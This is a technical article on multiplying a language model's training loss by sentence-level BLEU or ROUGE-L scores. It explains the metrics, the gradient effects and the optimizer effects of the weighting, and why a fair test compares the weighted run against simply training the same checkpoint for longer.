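# Scaling the training loss by a text-quality score, and whether it beats training for longer

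## How text generators are trained and scored

A language model is a neural network that takes any stretch of text and outputs, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model produces a translation, a summary or a recipe by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the step. Developers train it on text they trust by raising the probability of each token that actually comes next. To test how well it writes, though, they usually have it generate text and then compute a score such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases the output shares with a human-written text.

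Some developers try to improve a model's text by multiplying the training loss, the number that training reduces, by a score such as BLEU or ROUGE. The score may well rise afterwards, but developers usually apply the multiplied loss in an extra stage of training, and the extra training alone may improve the text.

### Predicting the next token

The text that the model has to reproduce is the reference. For a reference of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the standard training loss, the cross-entropy loss, as

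$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The term is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. If the task has an input, such as a German sentence or a list of ingredients, the model's probabilities depend on that too. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by $T$, so that a long recipe and a short one count equally. This matters when each example's loss will be multiplied by a number, because the plain sum already gives long examples more influence.

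After each batch of examples, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each of the network's parameters. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training data is an epoch. Developers commonly train for several epochs, save the parameters along the way as checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data, which they hold back from training.

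Throughout training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even when it would have written something different itself. This method, called teacher forcing, gives the model a clear correction at every position. Terven and colleagues still describe token-level cross-entropy as the main objective in many text-generating systems.

When the model generates text, it must continue from its own output, including any mistakes, instead of from the true preceding tokens. Ranzato and colleagues call this discrepancy exposure bias. Training exposes the model only to correct text, so a single wrong word leaves it in a position that training never covered, and further errors can accumulate.

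### Turning probabilities into text

The method for picking tokens from the model's probabilities affects the score. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, which doesn't always produce the most likely text. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its most likely continuation has probability 0.3, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and misses one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

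Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the $k$ most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. The computation required grows in proportion to $k$. Ranzato and colleagues report that beam search typically adds one or two BLEU points without any change to the model. If two models are compared using different decoding methods, a gain of that size could easily hide the effect of a new loss or be mistaken for it.

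We can also infer little about the finished text from the loss. Suppose a model has reached "bake at" and gives the correct next token, 350, a probability of 0.40. The loss on that token is 0.92, however the model spreads the remaining 0.60. Greedy decoding writes 350 if sixty other tokens share the 0.60 evenly, but it writes 530 if that token alone gets 0.45.

### What BLEU and ROUGE-L count

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed grading a machine translation by its closeness to professional human ones. It starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that also occur in the reference translation. A bad translation can still have high precision. For single words, the output "the the the the the the the" scores 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every word of it occurs there. *BLEU* therefore clips the count, crediting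 an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference, which lowers this output's score to 2 out of 7.

For one output and one reference, Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017), in *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, set the calculation out in a form equivalent to this:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

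$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ of the output, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions, and the 4 in BLEU-4 is the usual maximum n-gram length. The brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, because a two-word output such as "of the" could otherwise get a perfect precision against a long sentence and keep it as its score. An output half as long as its reference keeps only 37% of its score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report it in points.

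Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, adding up the matches over all sentences before dividing. They warn that scores on single sentences often depart from human judgment. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". The geometric mean makes this worse, because one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely happens over thousands of sentences but is very common in a single short one, and Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that sentence-level BLEU can be "meaningless" as a result. A loss that weights each training example by BLEU has to use these sentence-level scores.

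BLEU scores also depend on the settings used to compute them. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one English–Finnish system at 22.04 points against one reference and 25.25 against two. Changing how software split the text into words moved scores by as much as 1.8 points, more than the gain many papers report. Post's program SacreBLEU splits text in one standard way and prints the settings beside the score.

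ROUGE comes from the grading of summaries. The variant ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined, looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

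$R$ is recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, and $P$ is precision. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the F1 score, which simplifies to $2\,\text{LCS}/(m+n)$. The summarization contests of the time set $\beta$ so high that only recall counted, so readers need to know $\beta$ to interpret a ROUGE-L score. Lin argues that ROUGE-L works reliably on single sentences, and it does avoid BLEU's collapse to zero. But Lin's own example shows a limit, because "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

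Two other common scores in this literature are METEOR and CIDEr. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie) matches single words, including synonyms and words that share a stem. It gives recall more weight than precision and penalizes differences in word order. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) scores an image caption by its similarity to several human captions, giving less weight to n-grams that are common across the dataset.

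### A wrong temperature against a sound paraphrase

The weakness shows, for example, when the reference is the recipe line "bake at 350 degrees for 30 minutes". One model copies the line but changes 350 to 530, and another gives the same instruction in different words.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | bake at 530 degrees for 30 minutes | cook for half an hour in a 350 degree oven |
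| Matching single words | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 |
| Matching 2-grams | 4 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Matching 3-grams | 2 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Matching 4-grams | 1 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.49 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | 6 words | 1 word |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Output B is correct and a cook could follow it, while output A would ruin the dish and might start a fire. Yet A scores far higher on both metrics. B shares only "for" and "350" with the reference, and ROUGE-L can count just one of them because they appear in the opposite order. BLEU doesn't distinguish A's dangerous substitution from a harmless one, so "bake at three-fifty degrees for 30 minutes" also gets 0.49.

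Smoothing does not correct the ranking. Zhukov and colleagues stabilized their training by adding one to each match count and each total. The same adjustment here raises B to 0.14 and A to 0.59. METEOR narrows the gap because it accepts "degree" for "degrees", but A still scores higher, 0.84 to 0.35, under the published formula with exact and stemmed matches.

Grading one sentence against one reference is arguably a misuse of BLEU. Papineni and colleagues expect accidents of wording to cancel out when several systems are scored on the same large test set, against references from translators with different styles. That reasoning supports using BLEU to rank systems, up to a point, but it helps much less when a single example's score sets that example's weight in training.

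### Why the score cannot simply replace the loss

Gradient descent cannot train a model on BLEU directly, even if BLEU is what people care about. The model in the earlier example gives 530 a probability of 0.45 and 350 a probability of 0.40. Suppose it gets the rest of the line right, and a small change in the parameters raises the probability of 350 to 0.41. The greedy output does not change, so BLEU stays at 0.49 and the gradient is zero. BLEU changes only when 350 overtakes 530, which changes the output and raises the score to 1. As a function of the parameters, BLEU is therefore flat almost everywhere, and its gradient is undefined at the jumps.

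The discrete words are a bigger obstacle than the counting. Zhukov and colleagues rewrote the n-gram counts as matrix operations that have derivatives, but the matrices still represent each word as a row of zeros with a single 1, and such a row cannot shift gradually towards another word. Ranzato and colleagues add that finding the best-scoring output is also difficult, because it means searching through a huge number of word combinations.

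To get around this, researchers can sample outputs from the model and treat the score as a reward, or build a smooth approximation of the score. The simplest method is to treat the score as a fixed number and multiply the cross-entropy loss by it, which gives the score-weighted loss.

All of these try to repair the mismatch between training models on token probabilities and judging them on whole texts. There is solid evidence that one measure can improve while the other gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained many models of very different sizes to translate between English and German, using about 2.2 billion sentence pairs. In some test sets, the references were translations, which tend to be plainer than text originally written in that language. On those sets, cross-entropy loss kept falling as the models grew, but BLEU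 scores also began to fall past a certain size, meaning the translations matched the references less well. BLEURT, a score computed by a neural network, followed the same pattern as BLEU, so the cause is probably not a quirk of how BLEU counts n-grams.

But on test sets whose references were original text, the same models showed a smooth relationship between lower loss and higher BLEU. Ghorbani and colleagues varied model size, not the number of epochs, so their result does not establish what longer training does. It does make longer training a plausible explanation for a higher score. If plain cross-entropy is still falling when a developer stops, a few more epochs of the same training might raise BLEU without any weighting.

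Suppose a developer trains a model with the plain loss, adds a stage with the score-weighted loss, and finds that BLEU has gone up. The gain could come from the new loss, the extra training, or both. Comparing the model with the checkpoint from before the extra stage cannot separate these effects, because that checkpoint had neither. Zhukov and colleagues controlled for this when they tested a smooth stand-in for BLEU. They trained translation models for 20 epochs with cross-entropy, picked the best checkpoint on validation data, and continued from it for 5 more epochs with their new loss, with a reinforcement-learning method, or with cross-entropy again. Only the cross-entropy continuation shows how much the 5 extra epochs add without a change of loss.

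## Building the score-weighted loss and working out its effect

The score-weighted loss takes about ten lines of code. For each example in a batch, the software gets an output from the model, scores it against the reference with BLEU, ROUGE-L or a similar metric, and turns the score into a weight. It also computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the reference, with teacher forcing, and multiplies that loss by the weight. For a batch of $n$ examples with scores $s_i$ and cross-entropy losses $L_i$,

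$$L_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = f(s_i)$$

Here $w$ is a weight. The developer has to choose the rule $f$. Setting $f(s) = s$ gives more weight to examples the model already does well on, while $f(s) = 1 - s$ gives more weight to those it does badly on.

In simplified code for PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, one step looks like this:

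```python
with torch.no_grad():                     # no gradient through this block
    outputs = generate(model, inputs)
    s = score_each(outputs, references)   # one score per example
    w = f(s)
    w = w / running_mean(w)               # keeps the average weight near 1

token_loss = cross_entropy(model, inputs, references)   # one loss per token
example_loss = token_loss.mean(dim=1)     # leaving out padding
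loss = (w * example_loss).mean()
loss.backward()
```

The first line detaches the weight, which means that the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Many training libraries return only the average loss over a batch. Multiplying that average by the batch's average score gives every example in the batch the same weight, so the scores affect only how large a step the batch causes.

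### Why adding the score has no effect

A developer might instead add the score to the loss, as in $L + \lambda(1 - s)$, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. This does nothing, because the gradient of $s$ is zero almost everywhere:

$$\nabla\big(L + \lambda(1-s)\big) = \nabla L, \qquad \nabla\big((1-s)\,L\big) = (1-s)\,\nabla L$$

Adding the score to the loss leaves every training step the same as with plain cross-entropy, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Multiplying the loss by the score changes the length of each example's gradient but not its direction.

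Tiwari, Sinan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem while training dialogue models, as they report in *Hi Model, generating "nice" instead of "good" is not as bad*. They wanted to stop penalizing a model for replies that mean the same as the reference in different words. Their score is a weighted sum of two similarities between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text. One similarity compares the reply with the conversation so far, and the other compares it with the reference. When they added this score to the cross-entropy loss, the model performed the same as with cross-entropy alone. They attributed this to the missing gradient and multiplied the loss by one minus the score instead.

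The mistake is easy to overlook because $L + \lambda(1-s)$ falls when the outputs improve, which makes the score appear to be helping training. The added term can affect the final model if the developer uses the total to pick a checkpoint, since that favors checkpoints with high scores. The multiplied loss can also mislead. $(1-s)L$ falls when $s$ rises, even if $L$ doesn't change, so the unweighted cross-entropy is worth recording as well.

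Detaching matters when the score does have a gradient. The final loss of Tiwari and colleagues replaces the fixed score with a second network, which estimates the score from the model's output probabilities. Those probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so without detaching, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(wL) = w\,\nabla L + L\,\nabla w$$

When $w$ is one minus the estimate, the second term pushes the model towards outputs with high estimates. This may be useful, but it is a different method from reweighting and can fail in different ways.

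### The push on each token

The weight changes how hard training pushes the model towards the reference, but not which way. The network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the list of logits at position $t$, $\pi_t$ the list of probabilities and $e_{y_t}$ a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, gradient descent on the weighted loss moves the logits in the direction

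$$-\nabla_{z_t}(w L_t) = w\,(e_{y_t} - \pi_t)$$

The model in the "bake at" example gave 350 a probability of 0.40 and 530 a probability of 0.45. Plain cross-entropy raises the logit of 350 by 0.60 and lowers the logit of 530 by 0.45, in units of the learning rate. Weighting the loss by the BLEU score of the model's output, 0.49, shrinks these changes to 0.29 and 0.22. Weighting it by one minus the score shrinks them to 0.31 and 0.23, so the two opposite rules have almost the same effect in this example.

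Li, He and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a non-negative weight can strengthen, weaken or remove the push towards the reference token, but cannot reverse it. So where the model's own output differs from the reference, the score-weighted loss never directly raises that output's probability, even if the output is better.

The paraphrase of the recipe line that began with "cook" instead of "bake" was sound, but its BLEU score was 0. Weighting the loss by one minus the score therefore applies the full push away from "cook" and towards "bake", while weighting by the score applies no push. At best, a score-weighted loss avoids discouraging a good paraphrase. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to a reward, so they can encourage a good paraphrase if the reward function scores it well.

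All tokens share the network's parameters, so an update that changes one token's probability also shifts the probabilities of others. Li and colleagues limit their claim to the direct effect, and an output could still become more likely as a side effect of other updates.

### Where training with fixed weights ends up

The effect on the finished model depends on whether an input has one reference or several. Suppose a training set contains several recipes for the same dish. Let $p(y|x)$ be the share of recipe $y$ among those for dish $x$, $q(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives it, and $w(x,y)$ its weight. If the weights stay fixed, the average loss on this dish is

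$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\,w(x,y)\,\log q(y|x)$$

Now let $Z$ be the sum of $p(y|x)\,w(x,y)$ over all the recipes, and let $r(y|x) = p(y|x)\,w(x,y)/Z$. The values of $r$ add up to 1, so $r$ is a probability distribution, and the loss is $Z$ times the cross-entropy between $r$ and $q$. A cross-entropy of this kind is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best possible model is therefore

$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'|x)\,w(x,y')}$$

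With equal weights, this is just $p(y|x)$, so the model learns to produce each recipe as often as it occurs in the data. Unequal weights tilt those shares:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score of the model's output against it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Optimum with plain cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Optimum with weight $s$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Optimum with weight $1-s$ | 0.45 | 0.55 |

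The first share under score weighting is $(0.6 \times 0.5) / (0.30 + 0.04)$. The table assumes references of equal length. The code above averages the loss over each example's tokens, which already multiplies the loss by $1/T$ and shifts the optimum towards shorter references.

The scores in the table measure how closely the model's current output resembles each reference, not which reference is the better recipe. Score weighting here therefore reinforces the text the model already tends to write, whether or not it is good.

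In practice the weights also change as the model does. Suppose the model outputs whichever reference it gives the higher probability, and the two references score 0.1 against each other. If reference 1 starts out more likely, the scores are 1 and 0.1, and score weighting brings the share of reference 1 to 0.94. If reference 2 starts out more likely, score weighting brings its share to 0.87. Score weighting therefore reinforces whichever reference starts out more likely, even if it is less common in the data. With weight $1-s$, the more likely reference gets a weight of zero, so training shifts probability to the other reference until that one becomes more likely, and then shifts it back. The model ends up hovering around equal shares.

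Most training sets have only one reference for each input, so $p(y|x)$ is 1 for that reference. The optimum also gives it a probability of 1, whatever positive weight the example has. If the model is flexible enough to fit every input separately, the weights don't change the optimum. Any benefit from the score must then come either from the model's failure to fit everything, which forces it to favor some examples over others, or from the path it takes before training stops.

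### Favoring good outputs or bad ones

There is a reasonable case for either direction. Weighting by $1-s$ concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn. Several losses apply the same idea to single predictions. Focal loss gives less weight to easy examples, and MiLe Loss gives more weight to tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain (both are mentioned in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, 2026). *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides some theoretical support, showing that for simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary can speed up training.

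But that theory assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes, which rules out many kinds of labeling error. A low score on a text can mean that the model has something to learn, that the reference is bad, or that the model's output says the same thing in different words. Li and colleagues similarly note that a reference token with a low probability may carry valuable new information, or the model may have assigned high probability to a sensible alternative. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients in both cases, and weighting by $1-s$ adds to that emphasis.

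Some recent methods for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen texts, therefore go the other way. *PriFT* (2026) lists three that emphasize tokens the model already supports. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the token's own probability $p$, and ProFit drops tokens whose probability is too low. TALR uses the weight

$$w = \max\big(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\big)$$

where $\tau$ depends on the typical loss in the batch. According to *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes the same rule in terms of the loss, the floor of 0.01 stops the weights of very hard tokens from vanishing. A score-weighted loss that uses $f(s) = s$ arguably needs a floor as well.

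These methods can treat each token differently, while BLEU gives one weight to the whole example. In the recipe line with the wrong temperature, the weight of 0.49 applies equally to "bake", which the model got right, and "350", which it got wrong, so a score-weighted loss cannot direct extra training at the mistake.

Which direction works better may depend on the measure of success. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) compares rules for choosing training tokens in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Every run started from the same model and trained for 300 steps on the same examples in the same order, with 32 tokens per example. Only the rule for choosing those tokens differed. Choosing by $1-p$, which favors hard tokens, reduced the cross-entropy loss on unseen text by much more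 than choosing by $p(1-p)$, which favors tokens of middling difficulty. But the $1-p$ rule lowered the average probability of the correct token, while the $p(1-p)$ rule raised it.

The logarithm in the loss explains how this can happen. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.6, but greedy decoding will almost certainly pick something else. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the loss by only 0.41 but may well change the output. Tokens with mid-range probabilities therefore probably matter more for a metric computed on greedy output, such as BLEU. DFT pushes hardest on those tokens, because its weight $p$ times the usual push of $1-p$ is largest at a probability of 0.5. The comparison involved choosing tokens rather than weighting whole examples, so it is only indirect evidence of what a BLEU weight would do.

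Results on recipes are also mixed. In *Losses that Cook*, Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on pasta, rice and sandwich recipes. They compared plain cross-entropy with a blend of 60% cross-entropy and 40% focal loss, which gives more weight to hard tokens. The blend raised the share of correct ingredients from 36.0% to 43.1% and the accuracy of quantities from 50.9% to 54.9%. However, it lowered the accuracy of cooking actions from 45.1% to 41.1% and of times from 52.1% to 48.5%. It also slightly lowered ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, from 27.3 to 26.1.

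In one well-known case, even the direction is unclear. Mohbat and Zaki (2024), in *LLaVA-Chef*, used BLEU and ROUGE-L to scale the loss in the last stage of training a recipe model. They describe a penalty that grows as the scores fall, which would favor the examples the model does badly on. Yet the equations they print reduce to

$$w = 1.01 \times \text{BLEU} + \text{ROUGE-L}$$

and this weight grows as the scores rise. A recipe with a BLEU of 0.05 and a ROUGE-L of 0.20 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with scores of 0.40 and 0.60 gets 1.00. Read literally, the formula gives the better output four times the influence of the worse one, and it gives an output that shares nothing with its reference no influence at all.

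The equations may contain an error, or the training may have used them as printed. Only the experiment's code could show which is true. Until someone checks it, nobody can cite the result as evidence for either direction, and anyone who reimplements the loss should say which version they used.

### Computing the score

A developer can score either the text the model writes on its own, called free-running output, or the text formed by joining the model's most likely token at each position during teacher forcing. The two can give very different weights. The second takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the needed probabilities for the cross-entropy loss.

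Suppose a model's free-running output is the sound paraphrase, with a BLEU of 0. During teacher forcing, it may still predict "cook" as the first word, but it predicts each later word from the true text "bake at 350…" and may get all of them right. Joined together, these predictions read "cook at 350 degrees for 30 minutes", which has a BLEU of 0.81 even though the model never produces that text when it writes on its own.

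Teacher-forced scores are therefore close to a count of correct next-token predictions, which cross-entropy already rewards. They add little information about how the model writes, and they miss the accumulated errors that motivated sequence-level scores. Free-running output is the better choice if the score is meant to measure the quality of the text the model generates, but it is much slower to produce.

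Sentence-level BLEU needs smoothing whichever output the developer scores, because many single outputs otherwise score exactly 0. With $f(s) = s$, these examples drop out of training, and they could be a large part of the data on a hard task. With $f(s) = 1-s$, they all get a weight of 1, so the score no longer distinguishes nearly correct outputs from nonsensical ones.

For rewards on single sentences, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) replaced BLEU with a score called GLEU. It counts the matching n-grams of one to four words together, computes precision and recall from that count, and takes the lower of the two. The copied recipe line with 530 degrees gets a GLEU of 13/22, or 0.59, and the correct paraphrase gets 2/34, or 0.06. The paraphrase no longer scores zero, but the dangerous recipe still scores about ten times as high.

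Scoring time rarely determines whether weighting the loss beats training for longer. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) calculates the scores on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. The program lists and numbers the distinct n-grams in a batch, counts them for all outputs at once and returns a separate score for each output. On a data-center GPU, it scored 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each in 0.019 seconds. NLTK, a standard Python library that scores outputs one by one on the CPU, took 0.764 seconds.

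The fortyfold speedup applies only to the scoring. Generating a free-running output of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 sequential runs of the model, or about 20 seconds at 20 milliseconds a run, while the faster scoring saves only 0.7 seconds. The speedup helps more with teacher-forced predictions, which need no separate generation. A developer who wants free-running scores could save more time by generating outputs once per epoch and reusing the weights, but the weights would then lag behind the model.

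TensorBLEU also compares token IDs rather than words, so a single matching word made up of four tokens can count as a matching 4-gram. Filipek recommends using such scores only during development and using a standard text-based program such as SacreBLEU for reported results.

### Step size and effective sample size

Multiplying the loss by raw scores usually shrinks it as well as redistributing it across examples. If BLEU averages 0.2, multiplying by BLEU cuts the typical gradient to about a fifth. Under plain gradient descent, the update is the learning rate times the gradient, so this has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by five. A model that improves after such a change may just have needed a lower learning rate. Dividing the weights by their mean, so they average 1, removes most of this confusion.

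The average should come from many batches. If the code divides by the current batch's average and the batch holds one example, every weight becomes 1 and the loss is plain cross-entropy. This can happen unnoticed when a model is so large that the developer has to process examples one at a time and add up their gradients. Subtracting the average instead of dividing by it would make some weights negative. Training would then push the model away from those references, with no lower limit on the loss.

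Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which reacts differently to a constant factor. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and updates each parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Multiplying all gradients by 0.2 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 0.2, and the factor cancels almost completely. Differences between the weights of examples don't cancel, because they change the direction of the average gradient.

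The cancellation takes time, however. With PyTorch's default settings, $m$ covers roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ roughly the last 1,000. If a developer continues from a checkpoint, keeps Adam's running averages and switches to a loss with gradients a fifth as large, the updates at first shrink to about a fifth of their normal size, and after 1,000 steps they are still only about a third. An extra training stage may be over by then, so normalizing the weights is worthwhile under Adam as well. Normalizing also keeps the weights from interfering with gradient clipping, which caps the size of unusually large gradients.

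Normalization does not fix another side effect. When a few examples carry most of the weight, each batch contains less information and its gradient is noisier. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same amount of noise. For four examples with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, it is $1.6^2 / 1.02$, or about 2.5. The weighted run gets through the same number of examples per epoch as a plain run, but in this respect it learns from fewer of them.

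The same formula shows when weighting has almost no effect. On a hard task, four outputs might have BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. One minus the score gives weights between 0.70 and 0.95 and an effective sample size of 3.95 out of 4. After normalization, the loss is nearly the same as plain cross-entropy, so an improvement in the text would need some other explanation. Weighting by the scores themselves gives an effective sample size of 3.0, because the largest weight is six times the smallest.

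### How long the weights matter

When each input has only one reference, the weights can change the path of training but not the optimum. Experiments on classifiers suggest that their influence on the path also wears off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, weighting the loss on one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often, but this difference disappeared over 1,000 epochs. At the end, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of an average test image, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

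They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labeled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights still had plenty of influence when most people would have stopped training.

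The shape of the cross-entropy loss accounts for much of this. Once a classifier gets an example right by a wide margin $m$, its loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying that by a weight gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 10 acts like a reduction of the margin by 2.3. If the model can classify every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed shift of 2.3 matters less and less.

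Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the same direction whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance after $t$ steps has the weights in the numerator and $\log t$ in the denominator. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, which fits with the hundreds of epochs that Byrd and Lipton needed. When no straight boundary can separate the data, the weights do change the final solution. The two recipes for one dish are an example, since no model can give both a probability near 1.

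Later work has confirmed that the effect of the weights fades and has narrowed down the causes. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1, and the models trained with different weights became alike after about 230 epochs. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the fading to the exponential tail of cross-entropy, not the size of the networks. With a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, a weight scales the margin by a constant factor instead of shifting it by a constant amount, so its effect lasts. In Wang's tests, this kind of loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

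Weighting the loss could still help a developer who plans to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and only 10 each of two others. With plain cross-entropy, the network learned the common digits first and began to tell the rare ones apart only around step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model of the process, training ends in the same place with or without weights, but the weights change the order of learning.

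The effect of the loss weights also depends on regularization. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Vo found the same on balanced data. Many fine-tuning runs use weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty, so the loss weights may keep some influence for longer in those runs than in Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment, which didn't use it.

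All these experiments used fixed weights, usually one per class, but scores change as the model learns. If a model trains long enough to memorize its references, every score approaches 1. The rule $f(s) = s$ then becomes plain cross-entropy, whereas $f(s) = 1-s$ sends the raw weights towards zero and, under plain gradient descent, nearly stops training. If the developer keeps dividing by the average weight, the few examples the model still gets wrong get most of the weight, and those are the most likely to have faulty references. So the same loss could help after two epochs, make no difference after fifty, and do harm somewhere in between.

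## Setting up a fair comparison with longer training

The effect of the weight is the difference between the score-weighted run and a continued cross-entropy run, which starts from the same checkpoint and takes the same number of steps with the plain loss. If $Q$ stands for a model's score on the test set, then

$$Q_{\text{weighted}} - Q_{\text{start}} = (Q_{\text{weighted}} - Q_{\text{plain}}) + (Q_{\text{plain}} - Q_{\text{start}})$$

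A before-and-after comparison measures the left side. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the weight, and the second is what the developer would have gained (or lost) by just training for longer. These invented BLEU scores show how far apart the two can be:

| | Model still improving | Model already overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Continued cross-entropy run, 2 more epochs | 21.6 | 19.2 |
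| Score-weighted run, 2 more epochs | 21.9 | 19.9 |
| Score-weighted run minus checkpoint | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Score-weighted run minus continued run | +0.3 | +0.7 |

For the model that is still improving, the before-and-after comparison makes the weight look six times as effective as it is. The same comparison hides that the weight prevents most of the damage from the extra epochs in the overfitting model. That weighted model still isn't worth using, because the checkpoint it started from is better. A report on a score-weighted loss therefore needs all three scores.

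### What extra epochs do on their own

Extra epochs of plain cross-entropy training can change a model's writing a great deal. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several language models on just 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each for 20 epochs, until the training loss was almost zero. The models then used greedy decoding to continue the openings of 300 news stories, encyclopedia articles and pieces of fiction, and annotators compared each continuation with the human original.

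After this training, annotators rated the continuations of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 at least as good as the original 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6%. For the much smaller TinyLlama, the rate rose from 4.9% to 34.3%. Yet both models became far worse at predicting human text. Llama's perplexity on the openings (the exponential of its average cross-entropy per token) rose from 36 to 389. If someone had multiplied the loss by BLEU during those 20 epochs, they would probably have attributed the higher ratings to the weight.

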